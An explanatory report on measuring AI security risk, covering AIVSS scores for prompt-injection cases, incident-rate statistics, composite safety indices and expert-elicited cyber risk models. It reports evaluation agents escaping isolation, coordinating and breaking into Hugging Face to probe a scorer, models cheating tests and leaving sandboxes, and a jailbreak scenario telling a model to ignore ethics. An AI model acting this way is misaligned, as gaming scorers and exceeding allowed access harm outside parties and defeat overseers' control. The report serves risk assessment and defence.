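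In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker uses prompt injection (hiding instructions in what the model reads) to slowly shift an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and does little damage. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the AIVSS score is 7.1, in the High band. The table below shows how changing only the evidence of exploitation affects the scores for this case and a much more severe one.

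| Evidence of exploitation | Goal manipulation (CVSS 2.1) | Tool misuse (CVSS 9.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using it | 7.2, High | 9.9, Critical |
| Someone has demonstrated it | 7.1, High | 9.9, Critical |
| Nobody has demonstrated it | 4.7, Medium | 9.7, Critical |

The formula barely distinguishes between demonstrated attacks and real ones. OWASP defends this by noting that attacks on agents are often written in plain language and need no special software, and that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published description into a working attack. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how easily attackers could act, not whether they will want to. In ordinary software, most flaws never attract attackers.

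Evidence of exploitation also changes the score least for the most severe flaws. The tool misuse case starts at 9.4, so the formula can add only 0.6 points, and the threat multiplier can change the score by at most 0.3 before rounding. A company with twenty critical flaws would learn very little from the formula about which ones attackers are using.

Small differences in an assessor's judgement can affect the rating more than real attacks do. If an assessor gave the assistant in the goal manipulation case 0.5 instead of 1 for long-term memory, its score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7, which is in the Medium band. Even a safeguard that stopped every attack could lower the score by only a third, to 4.7. OWASP calls that limit provisional.

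The formula also has no term for the number of attempts. The office assistant reads 200,000 outside documents a year, but it would get the same score if it read ten.

### Multiplying attempts by success

A risk estimate needs that missing term. The basic formula adds up the contributions of different types of attacker:

expected successes = Σ attempts × P(success | attempt)

The company had estimated 20 split-document attacks a year, each with a 6% chance of getting past both the assistant and the mail filter. Suppose it now adds two other types of attacker to the estimate. Spammers send thousands of copied prompts that almost never work. A professional group has a one in ten chance of targeting the company in any year and would make 300 attempts if it did, which averages 30 a year.

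| Attacker | Attempts a year | Success per attempt | Expected leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers with copied prompts | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Outsiders using split documents | 20 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Professional group | 30 on average | 3% | 0.9 |

The total is 2.6 leaks a year. A single average success rate would hide the fact that the spammers make almost all the attempts but the other two cause most of the leaks. The professional group would cause about nine leaks in a year when it attacks and none in other years, so a few quiet years would be weak evidence that the company has overestimated it.

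Sometimes the first success does all the damage, for example when an attacker needs only one password. The relevant figure is then the chance of at least one success in n tries:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 1% chance per try and 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The expected number of successes is one, but 37% of such attackers would never succeed and others would succeed more than once. NIST's formula has the same structure, with months in place of tries, and makes a similar independence assumption.

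### From 15 attacks to 1,000

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how much depends on that assumption. In the tracker's December 2026 results for prompt injection, reported by iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate: attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The highest rate was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). If every attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, these results would imply the following rates.

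| Model | Within 15 attacks (measured) | Per attack | Within 100 attacks | Within 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% | 14% | 79% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last two columns could be badly wrong. Argon might be completely open to attack in 2.3% of situations and resistant in all others. An attacker in a randomly chosen situation would then have only a 2.3% chance of success even after 1,000 attempts, because repeating an attack wouldn't help. The true figure could also be higher than 79% if the attacker learns from each failure, as Snyk's attacking model does. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse become less effective under sustained pressure.

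New techniques can also change the rate for many models at once. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers have begun to use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for instructions. Argon is probably harder to attack than Nemotron, given how far apart their results are, but an assessor who expects 1,000 attempts should test with much longer campaigns instead of extrapolating from 15 attempts.

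The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two deployments. A company that runs Nemotron and faces an average of one campaign of 15 attacks every ten years should expect about 0.09 compromises a year. A company that runs Argon, the safer model, but faces 100 such campaigns a year should expect 2.3, about 24 times as many.

### When nobody has recorded an attack

Assessors can rarely look up how many attacks were attempted, and often have only an empty incident log. An empty log is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred if many real attacks would have gone unrecorded.

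Suppose that successful attacks occur independently at an average of λ a year and that the company detects each with probability d. The average number it records is λ × d, and the chance that it records none is e^(−λd). Setting this chance to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound:

e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/d

If the company detects every leak, a year with none recorded is good evidence against an average of more than three a year. If it detects one in ten, that limit rises to 30, and if it detects one in 100, it rises to 300. The company estimated that split-document attacks cause 1.2 leaks a year. With a 10% detection rate, it would have an 89% chance of recording none at that rate, and a 30% chance if the true rate were 12. A year with no recorded leaks is therefore only about three times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

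Mell and Spring face a similar limitation because they estimate observed exploitation, and they admit that "we cannot measure what we cannot see". A single average detection rate can also hide a blind spot. A company might catch 90% of leaks sent by ordinary email but none sent through calendar invitations. It then could not use its log to put an upper limit on calendar leaks.

An empty log may also result from good defences. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes how OWASP dealt with this in its ranking of risks to applications built on language models. For the first time, OWASP combined expert votes (75% of the weight) with data from 6,639 recorded incidents (25%). Prompt injection stayed in first place even though it appeared in few of the incidents. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful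 attacks reach the public record.

That explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, since there would also be few incidents if few attackers were trying. Companies could tell the difference by counting the attacks they block. If the office assistant's filters stop 500 injected instructions a year, the threat is real and the company should keep paying for the filters. If the filters stop none, attacks may be rare, or the filters may be missing them. A company shouldn't remove a safeguard just because it has no recorded incidents.

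The upper bound calculated from a log with no incidents is also useless for estimating next year's risk if the company triples the number of outside documents its assistant reads, or if somebody publishes a new attack that anyone can copy.

### Two incidents that tests had foreshadowed

Some attacks move from tests to real systems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers used two tricks that red teams had already used. They told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security company, and they split the operation into steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, although some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

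Those tricks turned out to matter outside the laboratory. Still, the report describes only one campaign, and Anthropic could detect it because the attackers were using a model on Anthropic's servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no traffic to inspect. A low number of reported attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for one that its developer hosts and monitors.

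The second incident happened without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent group that studies AI capabilities, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared mainly to want to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Developers had often seen models cheat on tests and leave their sandboxes, but this time similar behaviour harmed an outside company.

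The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An incident count OpenAI made in the meantime could have left out one of its most serious cases, so even the developer's own log doesn't detect every incident.

A risk estimate should count the breach as one event, even though 700 agents took part, because they were sharing messages and acting together. Unlike in the espionage campaign, the exposure depends on how often developers give many capable agents a difficult task and a way to reach the internet, and hardly at all on how many criminals want to misuse the model. The formula for expected successes has to include the system itself as a type of attacker.

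One recorded event in a year rules out a rate of zero, but if events are independent and the assessor is sure to detect them, it is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. These incidents also don't show what share of theoretical attacks will eventually become real, since they are well known because they did. To estimate that share, researchers would need a list of demonstrated attacks, chosen before anyone knew which would be used, and a record of what happened to each. Software security has something close to this in CVE and CISA's catalogue, so it can produce figures such as 5%.

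### Observed frequency or precaution

Some assessors would give most weight to attacks that have occurred. Attackers ignore most software flaws, and companies that try to fix every flaw will fix the important ones late. Experts may also misjudge which risks matter. In OWASP's 2026 ranking, voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, so OWASP moved it up two places in the final list.

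But incident data has its own bias toward harms that people notice and report. A chatbot's false statement is easy to spot, while someone whose file is stolen may never find out or may prefer not to report it. The disagreement between OWASP's voters and its data could therefore come partly from differences in detection. Incident records also cover only past attacks, so the first large campaign with a new technique won't appear in them until after it has happened.

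The argument for precaution is strongest when a single event would be catastrophic. The risk of an AI-assisted biological attack should be counted before one occurs, because the first recorded case would come too late to serve as a warning. OWASP applies precaution more broadly, using a default threat multiplier of 0.97 for every flaw.

But if assessors treat every demonstrated attack as though criminals were already using it, they can't tell which to deal with first. Testers can also produce new demonstrations faster than companies can respond, so the rating would rise with the amount of testing even if the danger stayed the same. This precautionary approach is easier to defend for severe and hard-to-detect harms than for an assistant that occasionally leaks trivial information.

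OWASP's compromise in its ranking was a fixed split between votes and data, because "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the experts' judgement. A fixed split has the drawback that it gives a carefully monitored system's record no more weight than that of a system nobody watches. A standard Bayesian formula lets the weight depend on detection instead:

updated rate = (a + recorded events) / (b + d × years observed)

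Here the assessor treats the original estimate as though it came from *a* events in *b* years of perfect observation. A larger *b* means more confidence in the estimate. Suppose the company treats its estimate of 1.2 leaks a year from split-document attacks on the office assistant as worth one year of observation, so *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1. After two years with no recorded leaks, the estimate falls to 0.43 a year if the company detects 90% of leaks, but only to 1.0 if it detects 10%. With 10% detection and one recorded leak in those two years, the estimate would instead rise to 1.8 a year.

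The formula still requires a guess about a and b, and it assumes that attackers' behavior doesn't change. But the company can measure d by sending harmless dummy files out through the assistant and counting how many its staff notice. If they notice only one in 100, another year without a recorded leak will hardly change the estimate, and the company would do better to improve its logging than to wait.

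## Combining results into a composite score

Measuring attacks, exposure and detection takes time, and a manager may want one number sooner. A common shortcut is to convert the test results to the same scale and combine them into a composite score using a fixed rule, such as an average. The office assistant complied with none of the benchmark's harmful requests and leaked a file in six of ten red-team attempts. Suppose again that it deletes the log entry in 30% of repeated audits. The company could score these results as 0, 6 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. Their mean is 3 and their maximum is 6, so the choice of rule alone can double the assistant's score.

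### Measurement trees

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes measurement trees, which show every step between the data and the overall score. The leaves are the data, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it by a stated rule, which can differ from node to node. The root holds the overall score.

One of their examples has four data points: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the first two belong to one branch and the last two to another, averaging gives each branch a 2, and the root is also 2. Taking the maximum at every node gives branches of 3 and 2 and a root of 3. They also show the same data with the 1 in its own branch. Averaging then gives branches of 1 and 2.33 and a root of 1.67, because the 1 now carries half the weight at the root instead of a quarter. Regrouping the data doesn't change the maximum at the root, but it can change the average, so anyone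 who averages has to justify the grouping as well as the rule.

Drawing the tree makes such choices visible, but it doesn't show that they are right. Greenberg and colleagues say designers should base the structure on data analysis and expert knowledge, then check that each node measures what its name implies.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

In its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST has used measurement trees to combine much the same kinds of evidence as the company has. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications were chatbots for planning trips, planning meals or discussing a television series without spoilers. The spoilers stood in for information that a system must not reveal, such as private data.

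Each application went through model testing with a short, fixed list of prompts (in effect a small benchmark), red teaming, and field testing, in which people used it normally. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted all the results to a 0–10 scale, where higher means riskier, and combined them in the Contextual Robustness Index. The pilot version covers only "validity and reliability", which is roughly whether the application did its job.

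The table below uses the example results that NIST (2025) published for three of the applications. The last row shows what the overall score would have been if NIST had averaged the results of the three kinds of test.

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Published overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
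| Mean of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Each published score equals the highest of the three results above it. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the root takes the maximum, while the nodes below it use means, except for some in field testing that use medians. Red teaming therefore determined the trip planner's score, field testing the TV guide's, and model testing the meal planner's.

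The meal planner's 6.30 rests on the least evidence. It came from a script of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, a vegetarian guest or a budget of $50. Annotators gave the application 9.00 for not operating as claimed in this test, but only 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores came from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The second explanation is plausible because one prompt asks whether "the ingredients" should include cheese, which makes little sense without an earlier recipe.

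Taking the maximum carries such a result unchanged to the root. If the developer fixed every problem that the red-teamers and field testers found, the meal planner's overall score would still be 6.30. Fixing only the problems found by the scripted test would lower it to 3.39.

Choices lower in the tree can matter as much. For the TV guide, field testers' answers to five questions scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. NIST took the median, 5.00, and averaged it with the annotators' 3.58 to get a field-testing score of 4.29. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would have been 3.46. Red teaming would have been the highest result, and the overall score would have dropped to 3.55.

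Converting answers to a common scale also introduces weights that may be unintended. Field testers rated accuracy on a seven-point scale, but used a four-point scale to report whether the application had given them information it shouldn't have. The published scores fit a conversion that spreads each set of answers evenly from 0 to 10. Under that conversion, moving to the next answer changes the score by 1.67 on the first question and 3.33 on the second. The second question may deserve more weight, but here it gets that weight because it has fewer answer options.

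Even a single label can mix different harms. NIST counts a guardrail violation both when an application releases prohibited content and when it withholds permitted content. A meal planner that suggests peanuts to someone with an allergy gets the same label as one that refuses to give anyone a hamburger recipe. Annotators also had trouble applying the label. They answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 uncalibrated annotations, and the overall scores don't show that uncertainty.

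NIST says that comparing the columns is meaningless because each is for a different application and task, so it would be wrong to conclude that the meal planner is twice as risky as the trip planner. NIST's presentation *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the index's output as a tree, "not a single real-valued score". Mark Przybocki, who heads a NIST division, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST also does not set pass marks for its evaluations (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*).

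NIST plans to add weights and uncertainty measures to the index. Its more recent work helps organisations design their own assessments. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for doing so, and in September NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index

Unlike ARIA, the Systemic Risk Index from the research group EuroSafeAI ranks models. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the four risks named in the EU Code. They tested 18 models from nine companies. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer models, the reverse of NIST's scale.

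A model first answers each item as published, but this answer doesn't count because the model may have seen the item in training. The pipeline then rewords the item, makes its style more formal or casual, and changes its framing. It also asks the model to reconsider its original answer. Finally, another language model, Hermes 4 70B, invents a workplace where someone might make the same request, with documents and earlier messages.

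The average score gives the invented scenario as much weight as the four other versions together. With this weighting, Llama 4 Maverick scores slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, 60.7 to 60.3. If all five versions counted equally, DeepSeek would lead 65.5 to 63.7, because it did better on the rewritten prompts and worse in the scenarios.

Users of the index can switch from the average to a worst-case score, which takes the lowest result for each item and averages these minimums. This lowers every model's score, by amounts ranging from 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 36.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both have average scores of about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50 respectively.

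Some of that fall comes from requiring a model to pass all five versions of an item. A model that passes each version with an independent probability of 90% will pass all five only 59% of the time, so its score would drop from 90 to 59, while a model that always fails the same 10% of items would stay at 90. The fall therefore shows how inconsistent a model is, which is useful to know because an attacker can reword a request until it works. However, adding more versions would increase the fall even if the model didn't change.

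The worst-case score also depends on every version of an item involving the same harm. To check this, Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare 96 rewritten items with their originals, without knowing which model results depended on them. The harm was the same in 83% of pairs, but paraphrasing preserved it in only four of eight manipulation items. The audit covered three kinds of rewriting. If each independently alters the harm one time in six, 42% of items will have at least one altered version among the three. An altered version may be milder, but if it is worse, it is likely to set the minimum score.

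A scenario can also change more than the setting of a request. Emmerson and colleagues told Hermes to leave out rules about conduct so that the test would measure the model's own behaviour. But in one published example, which asks for propaganda against feminist movements, the tested model was instructed to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints". It had refused the original request but accepted this one. The failure is real, but the scenario partly measured the model's obedience to an instruction to ignore ethics.

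### Adding capability to the score

A model that agrees to help with a cyber-attack is more dangerous if it is good at hacking. The index therefore has a slider that combines the safety score, s, with a capability score, c, taken from a general index of model intelligence:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The slider sets w, from 0 (safety only) to 1 (capability only). At w = 0.5, an invented model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets √(80 × (100 − 50)), or about 63. A less capable model with a safety score of 70 and a capability score of 20 gets √(70 × (100 − 20)), or about 75. The first model scores higher at w = 0, but the second overtakes it once w passes about 0.22.

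This formula is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies its inputs, so a zero in either one makes the score zero. That is a poor fit for misuse, which requires both willingness and ability. A model that agreed to everything but could do nothing would be harmless, yet with s = 0 and c = 0 it would get the worst possible score. A maximally capable model that never misbehaved would also score 0. Some penalty for capability is still reasonable, since a model that passed every test might fail elsewhere. Emmerson and colleagues offer the slider as a way to explore assumptions, and its output shouldn't be used as an estimate of how much harm a model will do.

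### How the rule changes the ranking

Ignoring the slider, the index's overall score for each company is the plain mean of its four risk scores. On the published dashboard, xAI scores 65.4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 71.2 for cyber offence, 60.2 for loss of control and 41.4 for harmful manipulation. Z.ai scores 62.8, 61.1, 65.0 and 48.1, in the same order. The table applies five rules to these scores. Because higher scores are safer on this scale, taking the minimum is equivalent to taking the maximum in NIST's method.

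| Rule | xAI | Z.ai | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.6 | 59.3 | xAI |
| Weighted mean, cyber offence counted twice | 61.9 | 59.6 | xAI |
| Weighted mean, manipulation counted twice | 55.9 | 57.0 | Z.ai |
| Geometric mean | 58.4 | 58.9 | Z.ai |
| Minimum | 41.4 | 48.1 | Z.ai |

Each company's results were the same in every row. A developer that knew the results before choosing a rule could pick one that put it ahead.

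Some comparisons come out the same under any reasonable choice of rule. Anthropic scores higher than every other company in all four categories, so it ranks first under all five rules. Greenberg and colleagues generalise this idea to trees with the same structure and rules, where one ranks above another only if it is at least as high at every node. By that standard, xAI and Z.ai can't be ranked against each other. Neither can Anthropic and OpenAI if the individual benchmarks count as nodes, because OpenAI does slightly better on some of them, including HarmBench. This standard would leave many pairs of systems unranked, but an assessor could defend the rankings it did produce.

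Each rule also gives developers different incentives.

| Rule | What it can hide | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | One severe failure among many good results | Adding tests that the system passes easily |
| Maximum risk | Everything except the worst result | Running fewer tests, and repairing only the worst failure |
| Weighted mean | Failures on tests with little weight | Improving on the heavily weighted tests |
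| Geometric mean | On a risk scale, every failure, if one result is zero | On a safety scale, even results without a very weak one |

The office assistant's mean risk score is 3. If the company added three easy benchmarks on which the assistant scored 0, the assistant would still leak files, but the mean would fall to 1.5 while the maximum stayed at 6.

But a maximum tends to rise as more tests are run, even when the true risk stays the same. Suppose a system's true score is 3 on every test, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three results will be about 3.8 on average, and the highest of ten about 4.5. A developer that tested thoroughly would look worse than one that barely tested, so a maximum is fair only when every system takes the same tests with similar sample sizes.

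Weights let an assessor count a dangerous failure more than a trivial one, but equal weights are also a choice. In the Systemic Risk Index, the loss-of-control score depends on one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions about things like whether the model wants power, while the harmful manipulation score combines eleven sets of results. Because the index weights its four categories equally, the loss-of-control questions have eleven times as much influence on the overall score as any one set of manipulation results.

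*ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* rescales measures such as performance and robustness around preset thresholds, then takes their weighted mean. If 0.9 is the lower threshold for robustness and the rescaling maps it to 0.5, a robustness of 0.81 becomes 0.45. Missing a threshold lowers the system's score a lot, but good results on other measures can still make up for it. An assessor who considers a failure disqualifying, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, should check for it separately instead of giving it a large weight.

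The geometric mean gives different results depending on whether the scores measure risk or safety. The assistant's risk scores of 0, 6 and 3 have a geometric mean of 0, because the clean benchmark's 0 cancels the scores for the leak and the deletion. As safety scores, the same results are 10, 4 and 7. Their geometric mean is 6.5, equivalent to a risk of 3.5. Assessors who use the geometric mean should therefore apply it to safety scores, where one very bad result pulls the whole score down.

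### Using a composite score

A composite score is most useful for comparing versions of one system. If the company reruns the same tests with the same graders and rule after each update to its assistant, a jump from 3 to 5 is a good reason to look at the branches below. A high score can also trigger further testing. The meal planner's score of 6.30 justifies running more than eight prompts, but not withdrawing the application.

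Choosing between systems is harder because the one with the best overall score may be wrong for the job. The company worries mainly about outsiders hiding instructions in shared documents. The Systemic Risk Index includes InjecAgent, a benchmark for a very similar attack, but only as a diagnostic that doesn't count towards the overall score. Mistral has the lowest overall score of the nine companies, 17.9, but scores 86.0 on InjecAgent. Alibaba scores 48.3 overall and 63.0 on InjecAgent. If the company chose by overall score, it would prefer Alibaba to Mistral, even though Mistral's models did better on the test closest to the attack it fears.

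Readers may not notice such limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and complete a questionnaire. Twenty agreed they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed the dashboard makes clear that one score isn't enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small, and the questionnaire measured only what people believed they understood, so their actual understanding may have been worse.

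A composite score is easy to misread as a probability. The meal planner's 6.30 is an average of annotators' judgements, some about out-of-date information and others about dissatisfied users. It doesn't mean that 63% of its users will come to harm, or that 63% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's score of 73.5 on the Systemic Risk Index doesn't mean there is a 26.5% chance of catastrophe. Several of the benchmarks behind it record whether a model agrees to help with something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use the help.

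NIST defines risk by probability and severity, but its index contains neither. If the meal planner grew from 1,000 users to a million, the expected number of allergic reactions would rise about a thousandfold, but the planner's score would still be 6.30. Greenberg and colleagues leave formal validation of the index to future work, so nobody yet knows whether applications that score 6 cause more harm than those that score 3.

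A measurement tree can produce a risk estimate if its leaves hold the right quantities. For the company's earlier estimate of 1.2 leaks a year, the leaves would be the number of attacks and the two probabilities, and the root would multiply them. If the company entered the red-team result as a score of 6 out of 10 instead of a probability of 0.6, the root would show 12, which does not measure leaks or any other quantity.

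## Estimating harm with a risk model and expert judgement

The company with the office assistant could estimate its leaks from its logs and its red team's results. A developer that wants to know how much a new model would help criminals has far less data. It may have the model's score on a set of hacking puzzles, but nobody has recorded how many ransomware attacks result from releasing a model with that score. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, fills such gaps with expert estimates.

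Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyber-attack. Both papers date from December 2025. They build a risk model for each kind of attack, which is a harm pathway with a probability or quantity attached to each step. The result is a yearly sum of money:

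expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate because AI could attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster.

### Choosing a pathway and setting a baseline

SaferAI describes each pathway by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. In the cyber example, these give 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues kept the nine that are realistic, that have often happened before and that AI seems likely to help with. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They admit that this selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but they expect new ones to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

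They then break the attack into steps, using the tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. A step belongs in the chain only if failing at it would stop the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But if the steps are too small, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying them out, and the chain will miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate.

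The baseline is the risk if attackers make no real use of AI. It comes from incident reports, police and industry statistics, and case studies, and an expert reviews it. Each value is a range. In the model of a ransomware attack on a small company, for example, the best guess for the attackers' chance of running their own code on the victim's computers is 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. The source material for this estimate is weak, according to the note beside it.

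To find out whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three. He thought the falsified 85% for running code was too high and suggested 60%, which is closer to the original 50%. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and he knew some of the values might be false.

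### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

The next step is to estimate how AI changes the baseline. SaferAI uses two benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. SaferAI links each uncertain step in the chain to whichever benchmark seems more relevant.

For each step, experts consider five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They suppose that one of these is the hardest task a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and estimate how likely attackers with full access to that model would be to complete the step. Full access means that the attackers have already got round any safeguards, so the estimates are for an unprotected model.

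The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. For each value, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

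This takes a lot of work. The ransomware model needed 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts Murray and colleagues approached took part. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI, estimating this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. To save effort, SaferAI doesn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some hardly did. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit.

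### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI tried the procedure on a single step in a pilot published in March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

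The organisers invited 20 experts in AI and cybersecurity from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question, and the organisers excluded two of those because they had misunderstood what was asked. The remaining five worked in two discussion groups during a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes for each task, including the discussion. The table gives their final estimates.

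| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For the hardest task, group A nearly tripled the baseline, while group B raised it by only 50%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them greatly. Group B replied, in effect, that creating real malware means handling many connected problems rather than one tidy, isolated puzzle. It also thought few criminals know how to use a language model well. The groups had the same information about the model's ability but disagreed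 about how well solving puzzles predicts usefulness in real attacks, so a more precise benchmark score wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it looks. For the fourth task, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. If SaferAI had invited only group A, it could have reported a range of 70% to 75% for the hardest task and seen no sign of serious disagreement.

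Murray and colleagues summarise the experts' view as a 40% to 65% chance of success with a model that can solve all of Cybench. None of the five final estimates for the hardest task falls in that range. Averaging produced a middle position that no expert held, which is one reason the rule for combining conflicting estimates matters. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

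### A short chain with numbers

The following example shows how the steps combine. The baseline chances of running code, gaining administrator rights and collecting files are SaferAI's best guesses for the ransomware attack. All the other numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
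| Chance of running code | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 80% | × 1.14 |
| Chance of collecting files | 90% | 90% | × 1 |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $120,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected damage a year | $3.2 million | $11.7 million | × 3.7 |

Without AI, an attempt succeeds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 3.15% of the time, which gives about 32 successful attacks a year. With AI, it succeeds 6.48% of the time, which gives about 97. No row rises by more than half, but the expected damage almost quadruples. A developer that tested each ability separately could find only modest improvements and overlook their combined effect.

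SaferAI also works out how much each factor contributes to the increase, using Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total among contributors. When the factors are multiplied together, each factor's share is the logarithm of its change divided by the logarithm of the total change. In this example, extra attempts and easier access each account for 31% of the increase, and administrator rights for only 10%. Halving the success rate of any step would halve the damage, so defenders should start with whichever step is easiest to block, even if that step is gaining administrator rights.

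### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate is then 50% at every step, and multiplying three steps gives 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 72.9% of the time and unskilled ones 0.1% of the time, so the true overall success rate is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

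A Bayesian network keeps track of such connections in a diagram. Each node (a circle) stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. In this example, "skill" would have an arrow to each step, and each step would have a table with its probability for skilled and unskilled attackers. An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from a result to its likely cause. If an attacker completes the first step, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance of completing the second step is 82%.

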